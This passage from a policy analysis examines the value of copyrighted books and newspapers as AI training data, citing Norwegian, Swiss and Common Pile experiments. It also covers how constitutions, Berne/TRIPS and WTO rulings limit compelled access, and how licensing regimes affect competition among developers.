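These results give some support to the Norwegian government's decision to fund newspapers before books. But the tests favour newspapers, because summarising an article resembles a journalist's work and the team had no good automatic way to score creative writing. The team also repeated the fiction about five times to match the length of the other training runs, but the newspapers only two or three times. Nobody knows whether fiction would have done as badly with less repetition.

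The headline gain of 6.73% also reflects more than publishers' text. About 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words came from neither books nor newspapers. The base corpus included ordinary web pages, so it contained copyrighted text too. The nine specialised versions had more training than the base model they were compared with, which may account for part of their gains. Comparisons among the nine are more reliable, and they show a large advantage for newspapers over fiction.

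### Starting from a foreign model

The warm-started models gained almost nothing from the extended corpus. De la Rosa and colleagues report summed scores of 480.28 with the base corpus and 482.98 with the extended one, a difference of about 0.6%. According to the project's report, this difference is very small and needs to be tested for statistical significance. The warm-started models did best overall, although starting from a mostly English model hurt performance on some tasks.

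One possible explanation is that foreign models were already trained on Norwegian books. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* reports that researchers found works by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, the pirated collection that Meta and others used. But these works were almost all fiction, the genre that helped least, and Mistral has not disclosed what it trained on. More likely, skills such as summarising carry over from English, so training on Norwegian text adds less.

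This finding gives reason to doubt a prediction in Nasjonalbiblioteket's annual report for 2025, that access to newspapers would make its models perform far better. The library builds its current Borealis models on Google's Gemma 3, so they resemble the warm-started models in its own experiment. The prediction could still prove right if newspapers mainly add knowledge of Norwegian public life, which general benchmarks barely measure.

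The National Library of Norway publishes two versions of the data it uses to teach Borealis to follow instructions. The only difference, according to the library's *borealis-1b*, is that one includes 10,000 tasks derived from copyrighted newspapers. Comparing models tuned on each version would show what those tasks add, but it would not measure the value of training on whole archives.

Another Norwegian group, the research centre NorwAI, started in 2023 with a corpus of 25 billion tokens and has since greatly reduced the share of copyrighted material while adding data from industry partners, according to *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026). A state could likewise ask companies for text they are willing to share before compelling publishers to provide theirs.

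### English models without the news

A Swiss team found almost no loss in model performance after removing publishers' text from an English training corpus (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*). They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and deleted every site that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of the original and filtered versions.

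The model trained on all the text averaged 42.5 on ten general benchmarks, and the one trained without text from sites that had opted out averaged 42.8. Also removing the sites of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, gave an average of 42.6. These differences are too small to be meaningful. The opted-out text did help with facts from tables and lists, and with spotting false claims written to mislead a model.

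The researchers think other websites had republished many of the articles or reported the same facts. Some knowledge did disappear, since the model trained on everything scored 28.9% on multiple-choice questions about particular New York Times articles and the model trained without news sites scored 27.3%.

The Swiss and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. Thousands of English pages may report an American election, but a small Norwegian council's decision may appear only in the local newspaper. The Swiss team also removed pages that crawlers had once been able to read. It did not test archives that have always been behind a paywall, which are the ones a state would need to compel access to.

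Books may be harder to replace. *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models predicted text less accurately when their additional training omitted Books3. It suggests that books contain more carefully structured writing and fewer errors. However, one of its tests used public-domain novels, which favors models trained on books. Success at predicting the next word of a novel is also weak evidence that a model can answer a citizen's question.

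### Models trained only on open text

A state could avoid compulsion if works that anyone may use were enough to train its model. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this using 7.6 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text collected from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions and old books. Filtering out unsuitable material, such as duplicates and badly scanned pages, left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens.

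The team trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens from this collection. It averaged 54.7 on 11 benchmarks, against 53.4 for Meta's first Llama model, which was the same size and trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text. Comma did especially well at programming but scored only 62.6 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, against Llama's 76.2.

Kandpal and colleagues attribute that weakness to a lack of text about hobbies, sports and personal life, which people mostly write about on blogs. A law that required publishers to deliver books and newspapers would not supply that text. Comma also reached its results with hardly any journalism in its training data, since the team found only about 60 million tokens of openly licensed news.

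But Llama was an old model by the time of the comparison. Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 71.3 on the same benchmarks after training on 36 trillion tokens. The Common Pile team says it cannot fairly compare Comma with a model trained on so much more text. Comma's result shows that open text can match unlicensed text at a modest scale, but not whether it could support a leading model.

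### Old books from libraries

Libraries need no permission to scan works whose copyright has expired. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, totaling 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per volume. The volumes are long enough to help models learn to follow an argument over hundreds of pages. However, about 60% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so a model trained mainly on it would learn little about recent subjects such as the internet.

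Scans of old books also seem to be poor training material for their size. Before mixing their corpus, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source separately and gave less weight to sources whose models scored badly. They used the equivalent of a quarter of the Library of Congress's old books and repeated most research papers six times.

Smaller languages have much less public-domain text. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists about 204 billion tokens of public-domain books and newspapers in French, but 5.9 billion in Polish, 2.7 billion in Dutch and 0.5 billion in Danish. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) collected 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Developers can therefore get only a little text from the historical works that Denmark's library supplies.

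Strict licensing rules can reduce the supply further. The Dutch project GPT-NL excludes works whose licences require adaptations to carry the same terms, a rule that would exclude Wikipedia. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that the project does this because a model might count as an adaptation.

### A million books in tokens

A library of one million books with 100,000 tokens each would hold 100 billion tokens:

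1,000,000 × 100,000 = 100,000,000,000

Training corpora typically contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and Qwen3's was larger. The million books would make up about 0.3% of Qwen3's corpus. The Norwegian figures in the table are converted from words at 1.6 tokens per word, the ratio in the Mímir experiment.

| Text | Tokens | Share of a 36-trillion-token corpus |
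|---|---|---|
| Million-book library | 100 billion | 0.28% |
| Harvard's public-domain volumes | 242 billion | 0.67% |
| Norway's extended corpus | 131 billion | 0.36% |
| Norwegian books and newspapers in copyright | 43 billion | 0.12% |
| Bonnier News archive, 1991–2026 | 8.5 billion | 0.02% |

The same library would be large compared with the text available in a smaller language. It would be about three-quarters the size of the extended Norwegian corpus, which contained nearly everything the researchers could gather, and one and a half times the size of the base corpus. Norwegian books are shorter than the example assumes, however. The 492,281 books in the experiment averaged about 59,000 tokens, so a million books of that length would hold about 59 billion tokens.

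A newspaper contains few tokens compared with the data used to train a leading model. *Reading the News* (2026) describes a collection of 21.7 million articles from 35 years that Bonnier News, a Swedish publisher of national and local papers and magazines, gave to researchers. Removing duplicates and poor-quality text left 14.6 million. Sag calculates that the New York Times would need about 158,500 years to print the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. He uses the figure to argue that developers cannot license text on the scale they need, but it also implies that a leading model would lose very little text if one newspaper refused to license its articles.

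One newspaper would not matter much to a national model either. If the reluctant publisher in the earlier example has 500,000 articles of the same average length as Bonnier's, its archive holds about 290 million tokens, or 0.2% of Norway's extended corpus. A state that wants good Norwegian prose therefore needs most newspapers but can let a few withdraw. The exception is a newspaper that is the main source for a region or a minority language, such as one of the Sámi languages.

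Token counts can understate the importance of books, because developers repeat good text. Ten million books of 100,000 tokens each would hold a trillion tokens, and training on them six times could supply a sixth of a 36-trillion-token corpus. A country with very large libraries could therefore contribute noticeably to a leading model, if the repetition helped.

### Whether text is still scarce in 2026

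Repeating text helps up to a point. Kandpal and colleagues trained a second Comma model on two trillion tokens by going through the same mixture twice, so some sources appeared up to 16 times. Its average score was higher than the first model's, at 57.4 compared with 54.7. It improved at programming and general knowledge but fell from 52.8 to 45.8 on a set of hard science questions. The researchers had also changed other training settings, so repetition may not explain every difference. They think a mixture designed for the longer run would probably have worked better. Repetition also increases memorisation.

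Developers can also have one model write training text for another. Turkey's state research centre TÜBİTAK BİLGEM has published synthetic stories, web text and mathematics, and *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish model trained partly on them. A model can produce almost unlimited amounts of such text, but it can only write about what it has learned or been shown, so it cannot reconstruct a local newspaper's account of a 1987 strike that no other source recorded.

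Synthetic text can also bring back the dependence on foreign suppliers that many national programs want to escape. Providers may restrict the use of text their models generate, as some did for the Turkish project. The Common Pile excluded synthetic text because it was unclear whether developers may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works.

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text in another way. The model attempts a task many times, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and a developer can create new exercises without a publisher's permission. It works less well for judging whether a Norwegian letter has the right tone, and it does not teach the model facts that were missing from its training text.

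There is also good evidence that text remains valuable. Developers can freely collect less of it from the web because more sites are blocking their crawlers. Fan and colleagues report that opt-outs had removed 5–7% of the tokens in major web collections by April 2024, and 8% of those in their own corpus less than a year later. They warn that the harm to models could grow if more sites opt out. Qwen3's lead over Comma suggests that much larger corpora still improve models, although Alibaba's training methods may also have contributed.

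The supply of published text probably no longer limits progress in subjects where computers can check the answers, but it still limits what models know about places, people and events that only a few sources describe.

### Frontier, national and specialised models

A frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, has the least to gain from compelled access. Its developer already has trillions of tokens of English, and a million more books would add less than 1%. Recent journalism and specialist works could still fill gaps in the model's knowledge, but its developer can usually afford to buy the most useful archives.

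Compelled access would matter most for a national-language model that a state trains from scratch. In the Norwegian experiment, books and newspapers made up a third of the available text, and newspapers brought most of the improvement. A state that adapts a foreign model, as Norway does, should expect a smaller gain on general tasks. A government that compels publishers in order to become independent of foreign developers therefore has a stronger case if it also refuses to build on those developers' models, though its own model would probably be weaker as a result.

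For science, the evidence points to a modest benefit. Near the end of a long training run, Fan and colleagues added back medical sites that had opted out, and their model's score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0. The same addition did not help a model with much less training. Full access to paywalled journals might do more, since the Swiss corpus contained only pages that crawlers could reach. But the Common Pile already includes about six million openly licensed papers and nearly four million medical articles, so a state should first work out what the paywalled journals would add. It might also want to filter out dangerous material before training.

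A military model would benefit less than defence officials might hope. Analysts need to understand other countries' newspapers and technical journals, but a state can mostly compel only publishers at home. Much of the other text they need, such as intelligence reports and equipment records, is unpublished and already belongs to the government. An analyst looking for a fact in a particular article would do better with a model that can search the archive than with one only trained on it.

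## What constitutions and treaties allow

A state that wants published text for a national model may have to pay for it, and may not be free to override every copyright owner's refusal. Constitutional property guarantees mainly determine the payment. Copyright treaties limit how far a state may replace the owner's right to refuse, but they protect only foreign works, and only other governments can enforce them directly.

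### The US Fifth Amendment

The Valancourt court treated a demand for printed books as a taking of property, which requires compensation. Forced copying is harder to classify because the owner keeps the work and can still sell it to others.

In *Horne*, the raisin case behind the Valancourt ruling, the Supreme Court repeated an old statement that the government cannot use a patented invention without paying. A copyright is also an exclusive right created by statute, so the same rule should arguably apply to copyrighted works. But in 2021 the Texas Supreme Court ruled against Jim Olive, a photographer who had sued a public university for putting his aerial picture of Houston on its website without permission. The court held that infringement by a state body is not automatically a taking, because Olive could still use the picture, license it and sue others who copied it.

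When a government action is not automatically a taking, American courts weigh the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the action. If a ministry copied one archive for internal use, the publisher would lose one customer. A compulsory licence for every developer would remove the publisher's control over a whole market, but the publisher would be paid. Both measures have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge, whereas an unpaid licence for every developer would be much more vulnerable.

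If there is a taking, the government owes what the owner lost, not what the government gained. If a newspaper could have sold a training licence for $2 million and the resulting model saves the government $1 billion, the newspaper is owed about $2 million. An owner who lost nothing may receive no compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that Washington State owed none for taking the interest on some legal clients' deposits, because the clients could not have earned any net interest themselves. The government can also pay after the taking, as it does under section 1498(b).

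### The European Convention and the EU Charter

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, which the European Court of Human Rights confirmed in *Anheuser-Busch v. Portugal* (2007) includes intellectual property. Under the article, a state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, though it may pay less than the market price when it pursues an important public aim. If the state only controls how the property is used, it must strike a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's, which does not always require payment.

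A compulsory licence would probably count as control of the use of property. In *SIA AKKA/LAA v. Latvia* (2016), Latvian courts had ordered a music collecting society to license broadcasters at a rate it had not agreed to. The European Court of Human Rights treated the order as control of use and found no violation.

*Balan v. Moldova* (2008) is more helpful to publishers. Moldova's interior ministry had printed a photographer's picture of Soroca castle on identity cards without his consent. The court accepted that identity cards serve an important public interest, but found a violation because the ministry could have used another picture or signed a contract. The reluctant newspaper in the earlier example could argue that its ministry can also negotiate or use other text. This argument works well for a large national newspaper, which a model can easily do without, but less well for the only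 newspaper in a region.

Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires "fair compensation" in good time when the state deprives someone of possessions, and adds that intellectual property "shall be protected". The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. In *Luksan* (2012), the EU's highest court relied on Article 17 to reject an Austrian rule that gave a film's exploitation rights to the producer and none to the director. A law would look similar if it transferred all training rights in a newspaper to the state, but not if it gave the state a licence and left the newspaper free to sell the same rights to others.

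EU governments also face a stricter limit in ordinary EU law, because a directive lists the only copyright exceptions they may adopt. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled against a French scheme that let a collecting society license digital copies of out-of-print books unless the authors objected. The scheme did not ensure that each author knew about it. France therefore could not introduce a compulsory training licence for all published works, even if it paid generously, unless the EU changed the directive.

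### Article 300A in India

Under Article 300A of India's constitution, nobody may be deprived of property "save by authority of law". The article does not mention compensation, and property has not been a fundamental right since 1978. However, in *K.T. Plantation* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the deprivation must serve a public purpose and that a legislature that pays little or nothing must be able to justify this in court.

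The court applied the article to copyright in 2008, in a dispute over compulsory licences for radio stations. It accepted that the state could acquire copyright, wholly or partly, in the public interest if it paid reasonable compensation. The royalty in the Indian government's proposed training licence would therefore help the scheme survive a constitutional challenge, although authors who received nothing because they had not registered could still complain. A ministerial order without a statute behind it would fail because it would lack the "authority of law".

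### If owners never had a right to forbid training

Supporters of free training can argue that it violates none of these guarantees, because a constitution protects property as the law defines it, and copyright has always had exceptions. If training is fair use, as Judge Alsup held in *Bartz*, American copyright owners never had a right to forbid it, and a statute confirming this would take no property from them.

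Publishers can reply that the public's right to use their work must already exist. A legislature cannot avoid paying compensation by declaring that private property was always public. In *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies* (1980), the US Supreme Court stopped a Florida county from keeping the interest on a private deposit by calling it public money. Publishers can also point out that developers have paid for training licences, which suggests that the permission had value. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the same contracts often provide files and avoid lawsuits, so developers may have been paying partly for those benefits.

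The strength of the argument from existing exceptions in the United States therefore depends on whether higher courts confirm that training is fair use. The argument is also stronger for works published after an exception takes effect, since their authors never had a wider right. But it covers only copying. Even if anyone may train on an article, its publisher has never had a general duty to give a ministry a copy of its archive, so a law imposing that duty would still have to satisfy the property guarantees.

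### Berne and TRIPS

The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction of their works. Article 9(2) lets countries make exceptions that pass a three-step test. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Article 13 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, applies almost the same test to all exclusive rights in copyright. TRIPS also incorporates most of Berne's provisions, so the WTO can hear disputes about those provisions.

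Neither treaty controls how a country treats works that originate there. If its constitution allowed, a state could compel access to its own authors' books for a national corpus without breaching Berne. Compelling access to a newspaper's archive would be harder, because the archive is likely to contain reports from foreign news agencies, translated columns and syndicated features. The state would have to remove these or treat them as the treaties require.

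Under the rule of national treatment, a country must give foreign authors at least the protection it gives its own. A government could not pay domestic newspapers for using their articles in training while copying foreign ones for free, or reserve the royalties from a compulsory licence for its own citizens.

Berne also bars countries from requiring foreign authors to complete formalities, such as registration, to enjoy or exercise their rights. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that the EU's opt-out from commercial mining is such a formality. The EU could reply that it could adopt an exception with no opt-out, so adding one only helps authors. This is convincing if the exception would pass the three-step test without the opt-out. If it needs the opt-out to pass, authors must opt out to keep a right that Berne already gives them.

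India's plan to pay only for registered works raises a similar problem. A foreign novelist who lost the right to refuse, and then went unpaid because her work wasn't registered, would have good grounds for complaint. Some paperwork is unavoidable, though, because a collecting body needs to know whom to pay.

The Appendix to the Berne Convention also lets developing countries grant compulsory licences to translate and reproduce works, but these are of little use for AI. Translation licences are for teaching, scholarship or research, and reproduction licences are for systematic instruction. An applicant must normally ask the owner first and wait until a set time after publication, typically three years for a translation and five for a reproduction. The licence requires fair payment and generally forbids exporting the copies. The Appendix's drafters had printed textbooks in mind, and a ministry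 that copied a million works to train a chatbot would meet hardly any of these conditions.

### Two laws under the three-step test

A state might pass a paid licence law, which would let all developers train on any published work they can lawfully access. A tribunal would set the royalty, and no owner could refuse. Or it might pass a laboratory law, which would require publishers to send digital copies to a single state laboratory without payment. The laboratory could train models on the copies but could not pass them on. The treaties govern the laboratory's copying, while the duty to deliver the files falls mainly under the property guarantees.

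The test may not apply to either law. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026) argues that copies made for mining may fall outside the international reproduction right. That argument is hard to reconcile with Berne, which covers reproduction "in any manner or form". The countries that negotiated a 1996 copyright treaty also adopted a statement that storing a work digitally is reproduction under Berne. A laboratory that keeps a corpus for years would be unwise to rely on the argument.

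The most useful guidance comes from the WTO's *United States* (2000), a panel report on an EU complaint about music played in American bars and shops. According to Dogauchi's (道垣内) commentary on the case, *米国の著作権法 110 条(5)*, no international tribunal had interpreted the Berne Convention before. The panel rejected the "business exemption" in US law, which let restaurants and bars under 3,750 square feet, and shops under 2,000, play broadcast music without paying. Larger ones qualified if they used limited equipment. The panel allowed the "homestyle exemption", which covered businesses that used an ordinary household radio or television, but by then applied only to dramatic music such as operas.

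**Certain special cases.** The panel required an exception to be clearly defined and narrow, but did not ask whether its purpose was good. The business exemption was defined clearly enough but was too broad, because about 70% of restaurants, 73% of bars and 45% of shops could use it. The panel counted every business entitled to use the exemption, including those that played no music at the time.

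National security or cultural survival would therefore not justify the paid licence if its reach were too wide. The licence would be open to every developer and cover nearly every work. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* warns that such a broad statutory licence could fail on this point, even though its purpose is narrow. A defender could reasonably argue that few organisations train large models compared with everyone who copies books, but the panel was not persuaded when the United States made a similar argument about other users of music who still had to pay. The laboratory law should pass because it has only one beneficiary, and the panel accepted that the beneficiaries can define a special case.

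**Normal exploitation.** An exception fails if the free uses compete with the ways owners normally earn money from a right and deprive them of significant income. The panel included markets that were likely to become important and refused to treat existing practice as decisive. By American estimates, owners had licensed only 10.5% to 19% of restaurants, but the panel reasoned that owners cannot expect payment for a use that national law has already exempted. Otherwise, any exception could be justified by the lack of licensing it had caused. The argument that owners never had a right to forbid training is thus weaker under the treaties than under a constitution.

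Publishers already earn money from training licences, so the paid licence could fail the test of normal exploitation. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* concludes that an exception that conflicts with normal exploitation fails even if rightsholders are paid, because judges consider compensation only later, when they assess prejudice. On that view, unlicensed training on datasets compiled specifically for AI would probably fail however high the royalty, while most other commercial training might pass if the law required a suitable levy.

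Two other commentaries argue against such a strict reading. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* argues that treating a conflict as inevitable would prevent legislators from combining access to training data with payment to authors. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* argues that an opt-out removes the danger of a conflict, and that payment can prevent unreasonable prejudice from commercial training. The paid licence has no opt-out, so it would have to rely on the royalty.

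The panel quoted the records of the 1967 conference that adopted Berne's test, and those records support both sides. Under the reading in those records, photocopying in very large numbers may be forbidden outright, a rather large number of copies for industrial companies may be acceptable with fair payment, and a few copies for individual or scientific use may be made without payment. The delegates did not foresee developers who copy each work only a few times but copy millions of works, and they were not considering companies that use the copies to build a competing product.

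Other provisions of the Berne Convention weaken the case for the paid licence. The convention expressly allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and for recording music, provided the author gets equitable remuneration. The panel noted that the broadcasting provision can justify a paid licence even when an exception would fail the three-step test. The convention has no such provision for copying books and newspapers, so the long history of compulsory licences for music is poor evidence that a state may impose them on novelists.

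The laboratory law takes only one potential customer away from publishers, but that customer may be important in a small country. A panel would probably see little competition with publishers if the laboratory used its models for internal research, but the law could displace much more of the market if the laboratory released a model that companies used instead of buying licences.

**Unreasonable prejudice.** An exception fails this test if it causes, or could cause, owners an unreasonable loss of income. The state defending the exception must prove that it does not. The panel considered owners from every country, not just the complaining country.

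The paid licence could be permitted if it gave foreign owners a fair royalty. The laboratory law offers no payment, so the size of the owners' loss matters. A country whose publishers had never sold training rights could argue that they were losing little. Norway could not argue this, because its National Library already pays newspapers for those rights. If parliament replaced that agreement with free copying, a panel could use the payments to measure the newspapers' loss, though it would consider only the part owed to foreign owners.

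Under the treaties, the laboratory law is safer than the paid licence, even though it pays owners nothing, provided that the laboratory does only research. The paid licence would be safer if it excluded works that owners already license for training, but those probably include many of the works a state most wants. Under the property guarantees, the paid licence may be the safer one, because it compensates owners and does not require them to deliver anything.

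### Security as a justification

Article 73 of TRIPS, the security exception, could override all these limits. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. The most relevant is a war or other emergency in international relations.

*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019) was the first panel ruling to interpret the same wording, which also appears in the main treaty on trade in goods. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security needs, and the United States supported Russia, arguing that the panel could make no findings on the matter. The panel rejected this view and held that a country has wide discretion over what it considers necessary, but that a panel decides for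 itself whether an emergency exists. It defined an emergency as armed or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they create military or public-order concerns.

Russia still won. Its relations with Ukraine had collapsed in 2014, other countries had imposed sanctions, and the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict. In such an emergency, a government only has to state its security interests in good faith and show that its measures are not implausible as a way to protect them.

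In 2020 another WTO panel applied this test to copyright. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Saudi measures then prevented beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers to defend its rights, and the authorities did not prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service broadcasting beIN's programmes. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers was plausibly part of a policy of ending contact with Qataris. But it found that the exception did not excuse the failure to prosecute beoutQ, because prosecution would not have required any contact with Qataris and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

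A state at peace would struggle to invoke Article 73 for AI, because falling behind a rival's developers is an economic and strategic worry but not by itself an emergency. A comment on the Russian case in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia* (2019), however, suggested that the tensions facing the United States were already serious enough to count. Panels in December 2022 were stricter. They rejected American security defences of tariffs on steel and aluminium and of a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong, because neither situation was grave enough.

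If there were a real emergency, the model's purpose would matter. Copying a rival's newspapers to train a model for military analysts would easily meet the plausibility test. Copying novels from friendly countries to train a school tutor would look more like the refusal to prosecute beoutQ. A general model used by both soldiers and schools would be harder to judge, but the low standard would probably favor the government.

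Article 73 also covers traffic in "goods and materials" that supply a military establishment, and this provision does not require an emergency. A defence ministry could argue that its training corpus is such a material. But "traffic" suggests trade, and copying an article that nobody has agreed to sell does not fit that meaning well. The argument would at most cover military models.

### Who can enforce the limits

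Publishers can enforce the constitutional guarantees themselves. In the United States they can sue for compensation, usually in the Court of Federal Claims, and in India they can go to a state's High Court. In Europe they must go through their national courts before applying to the European Court of Human Rights. British judges can declare that an Act of Parliament violates the Convention, but they cannot strike it down.

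Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so a publisher in Paris depends on the EU to act against a foreign training law. Governments have brought some complaints about copyright. Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Issues Decision on US China Copyright Dispute* (2009) describes one that the United States began in April 2007, which was partly about China's thresholds for prosecuting piracy. At home, the publisher can also rely on the three-step test in national courts, because the test is part of EU copyright law and national judges apply it.

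A government that loses at the WTO can also block the result by appealing. Saudi Arabia appealed a panel report on its intellectual property measures in July 2020, when the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear a case. The WTO therefore could not adopt the report (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020). Qatar and Saudi Arabia ended the dispute after restoring relations. Some countries, including the EU's members and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States and India have not.

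When a ruling does take effect, the winner may retaliate by suspending trade benefits worth as much as the harm, which can be very little. After the case about music in bars, the EU and the United States asked arbitrators in 2001 to value Europe's losses, and the arbitrators put them at about €1.2 million a year (WTO 2017). The United States later paid $3.3 million to cover three years but never repealed the exemption. A large country could consider such a sum a low price for a training corpus.

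Retaliation outside the WTO could cost more. The United States can impose tariffs on countries it thinks treat American rights holders unfairly. But the US government argues that training should be free, so it may object more to a foreign royalty on American developers than to a foreign laboratory that copies American novels.

### Foreign works in a national corpus

Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs copying done there. A Japanese laboratory can therefore train on French novels under Japan's permissive exception, even if the same copying would infringe copyright in France. A French publisher that objected would have to sue in Japan, under Japanese law, or persuade the EU to challenge the exception at the WTO.

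The laboratory's power to demand copies is also territorial. Japan cannot easily order a publisher with no business there to deliver its files. The laboratory could use copies in Japanese libraries or buy its own, but it would probably still end up with many more complete archives from Japan than from abroad.

French law would matter again if the laboratory released its model in France and the model contained memorised passages. The European Parliament wants to go further. In March 2026 it voted 460 to 71 for a non-binding resolution to apply EU copyright law to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *From TRIPS to Training Data*. The article suggests that such a law might violate the TRIPS rule on national treatment, but it would be easier to defend if it treated European and foreign developers alike, since the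 rule protects rights holders and not the companies that copy their works.

If the EU adopted the resolution's approach, a state could still compel access to foreign works for a model it used only at home, but it would have to satisfy EU copyright law before offering the same model to Europeans.

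## Who would gain and who would pay

Within constitutional and treaty limits, a state can choose who may train on published works and at what price. It could let every developer train for free, charge every developer for a licence, or build a corpus and reserve it for developers it selects. This choice affects competition between AI companies as well as publishers' income.

### Free training for every developer

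If developers may train on published data for free, they avoid both licence fees and lawsuits. Lawsuits endanger small firms more than large ones. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in September 2025 was less than 1% of its $183 billion valuation that month. A start-up worth $100 million could not have survived a $150 million claim.

But a free-training rule does not give newcomers any text, and the largest developers already have most of what they need. Anthropic alone downloaded millions of pirated books and scanned many others that it had bought, though Baker exaggerates in writing that AI companies copied practically every published work on the planet. A new American company could not safely repeat the piracy after the *Bartz* ruling, and more websites now block crawlers. It would also have to bid against richer companies for paywalled archives.

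Developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download would benefit greatly from training on published data for free, because many of them earn nothing from the models. They would still risk legal claims over memorised passages. Foreign companies that train in the country would benefit as much as domestic ones, so the rule would not particularly favour domestic industry.

The rule would also leave AI companies free to restrict the use of their own text. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) points out that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Shimel runs a technology publisher, so he has an interest in the dispute, but the imbalance is real. A start-up could train a model on the New York Times for free, but it would break OpenAI's terms if it trained a rival model on ChatGPT's answers.

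### Whether licence fees favour the largest companies

In a September 2026 statement supporting OpenAI, published by The Intercept, the Justice Department argued that licence fees would harm competition because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them. Whether this is true depends mostly on how the fees are set.

Suppose a licence for a whole corpus costs a flat $100 million, the sum Baker says one AI company was prepared to spend on licences before it decided the plan was impracticable. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would pay 1% of that revenue, while one with $50 million would owe twice its revenue. Under a royalty of 2% of revenue, the form of payment India has proposed, the larger developer would pay $200 million and the smaller $1 million. The department's claim is therefore right about large flat fees but weak for a royalty that rises with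 revenue.

The Authors Guild, an association of more than 17,000 American writers, made a fairly convincing case to the White House that individually negotiated licences are readily available (Authors Guild, 2025). It listed deals by news organisations and by publishers such as Wiley, HarperCollins and Oxford University Press, along with new platforms through which authors can license their books. It also argued that licensing books and journalism would cost developers very little compared with data centres and electricity. The Guild does not want developers to have to license social media posts, user comments or corporate websites, and leaving these out would reduce the bill considerably.

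This evidence shows that many publishers are willing to sell and that large companies can afford to buy. It does not show that a start-up could afford a competitive corpus, because the Guild gives no total price, and OpenAI and Meta bought many of the news licences it lists. The comparison with data centres fits companies that train frontier models, but a small firm that adapts someone else's open model spends much less on computing, so a licence could be its largest expense.

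Legislators could exempt small developers. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026) proposes a British levy on developers whose models exceed a set level of computing power or capability, and on companies that offer such models to many users. These companies would pay for each major training run and again for the output of large commercial services. They could avoid the levy on any works they licensed directly. Foreign companies that offered their models widely in Britain would pay even if they had trained them elsewhere.

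This design largely answers the Justice Department's objection as it applies to start-ups, but Javanshir and colleagues do not propose specific rates or thresholds. A non-profit that trained a very large model and gave it away might still owe the training charge. Companies near a threshold would also have a reason to stay below it.

A charge that covered only future training would also favour established companies, which is why India's proposal includes revenue from existing models.

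### Whether fees would subsidise established media

The Justice Department also said that fees would mostly benefit established news organisations because they have published so much, and called such fees "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". But paying a supplier for material, even a large supplier, is a subsidy only if the price exceeds what the material is worth. The Authors Guild compares text with electricity, which nobody expects AI companies to receive for free.

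The department is right that a fixed payment per article would give the most money to publishers with the largest archives. Legislators could choose another formula, such as a lower rate after a publisher's first 100,000 articles. Small publishers do even worse under the current system of voluntary deals. News Corp and the Financial Times have negotiated with OpenAI, but Shimel writes that no AI developer has ever paid his company for training. It cannot tell which developers used its articles. Unlike free training, a collective licence would probably pay a publisher like his something.

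### A corpus for selected developers

A state that reserves its corpus for chosen developers gives them text that their rivals may be unable to buy. A chosen start-up might then compete with much larger companies in the national language, but every rejected start-up would face a subsidised competitor. Officials might prefer an established developer because it has the computing power to use the corpus well, and the corpus would then extend its lead.

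Norway has partly avoided this problem by keeping the newspapers' text inside the National Library and letting anyone build on the finished models. Another state could give companies the text on condition that they release their models' weights.

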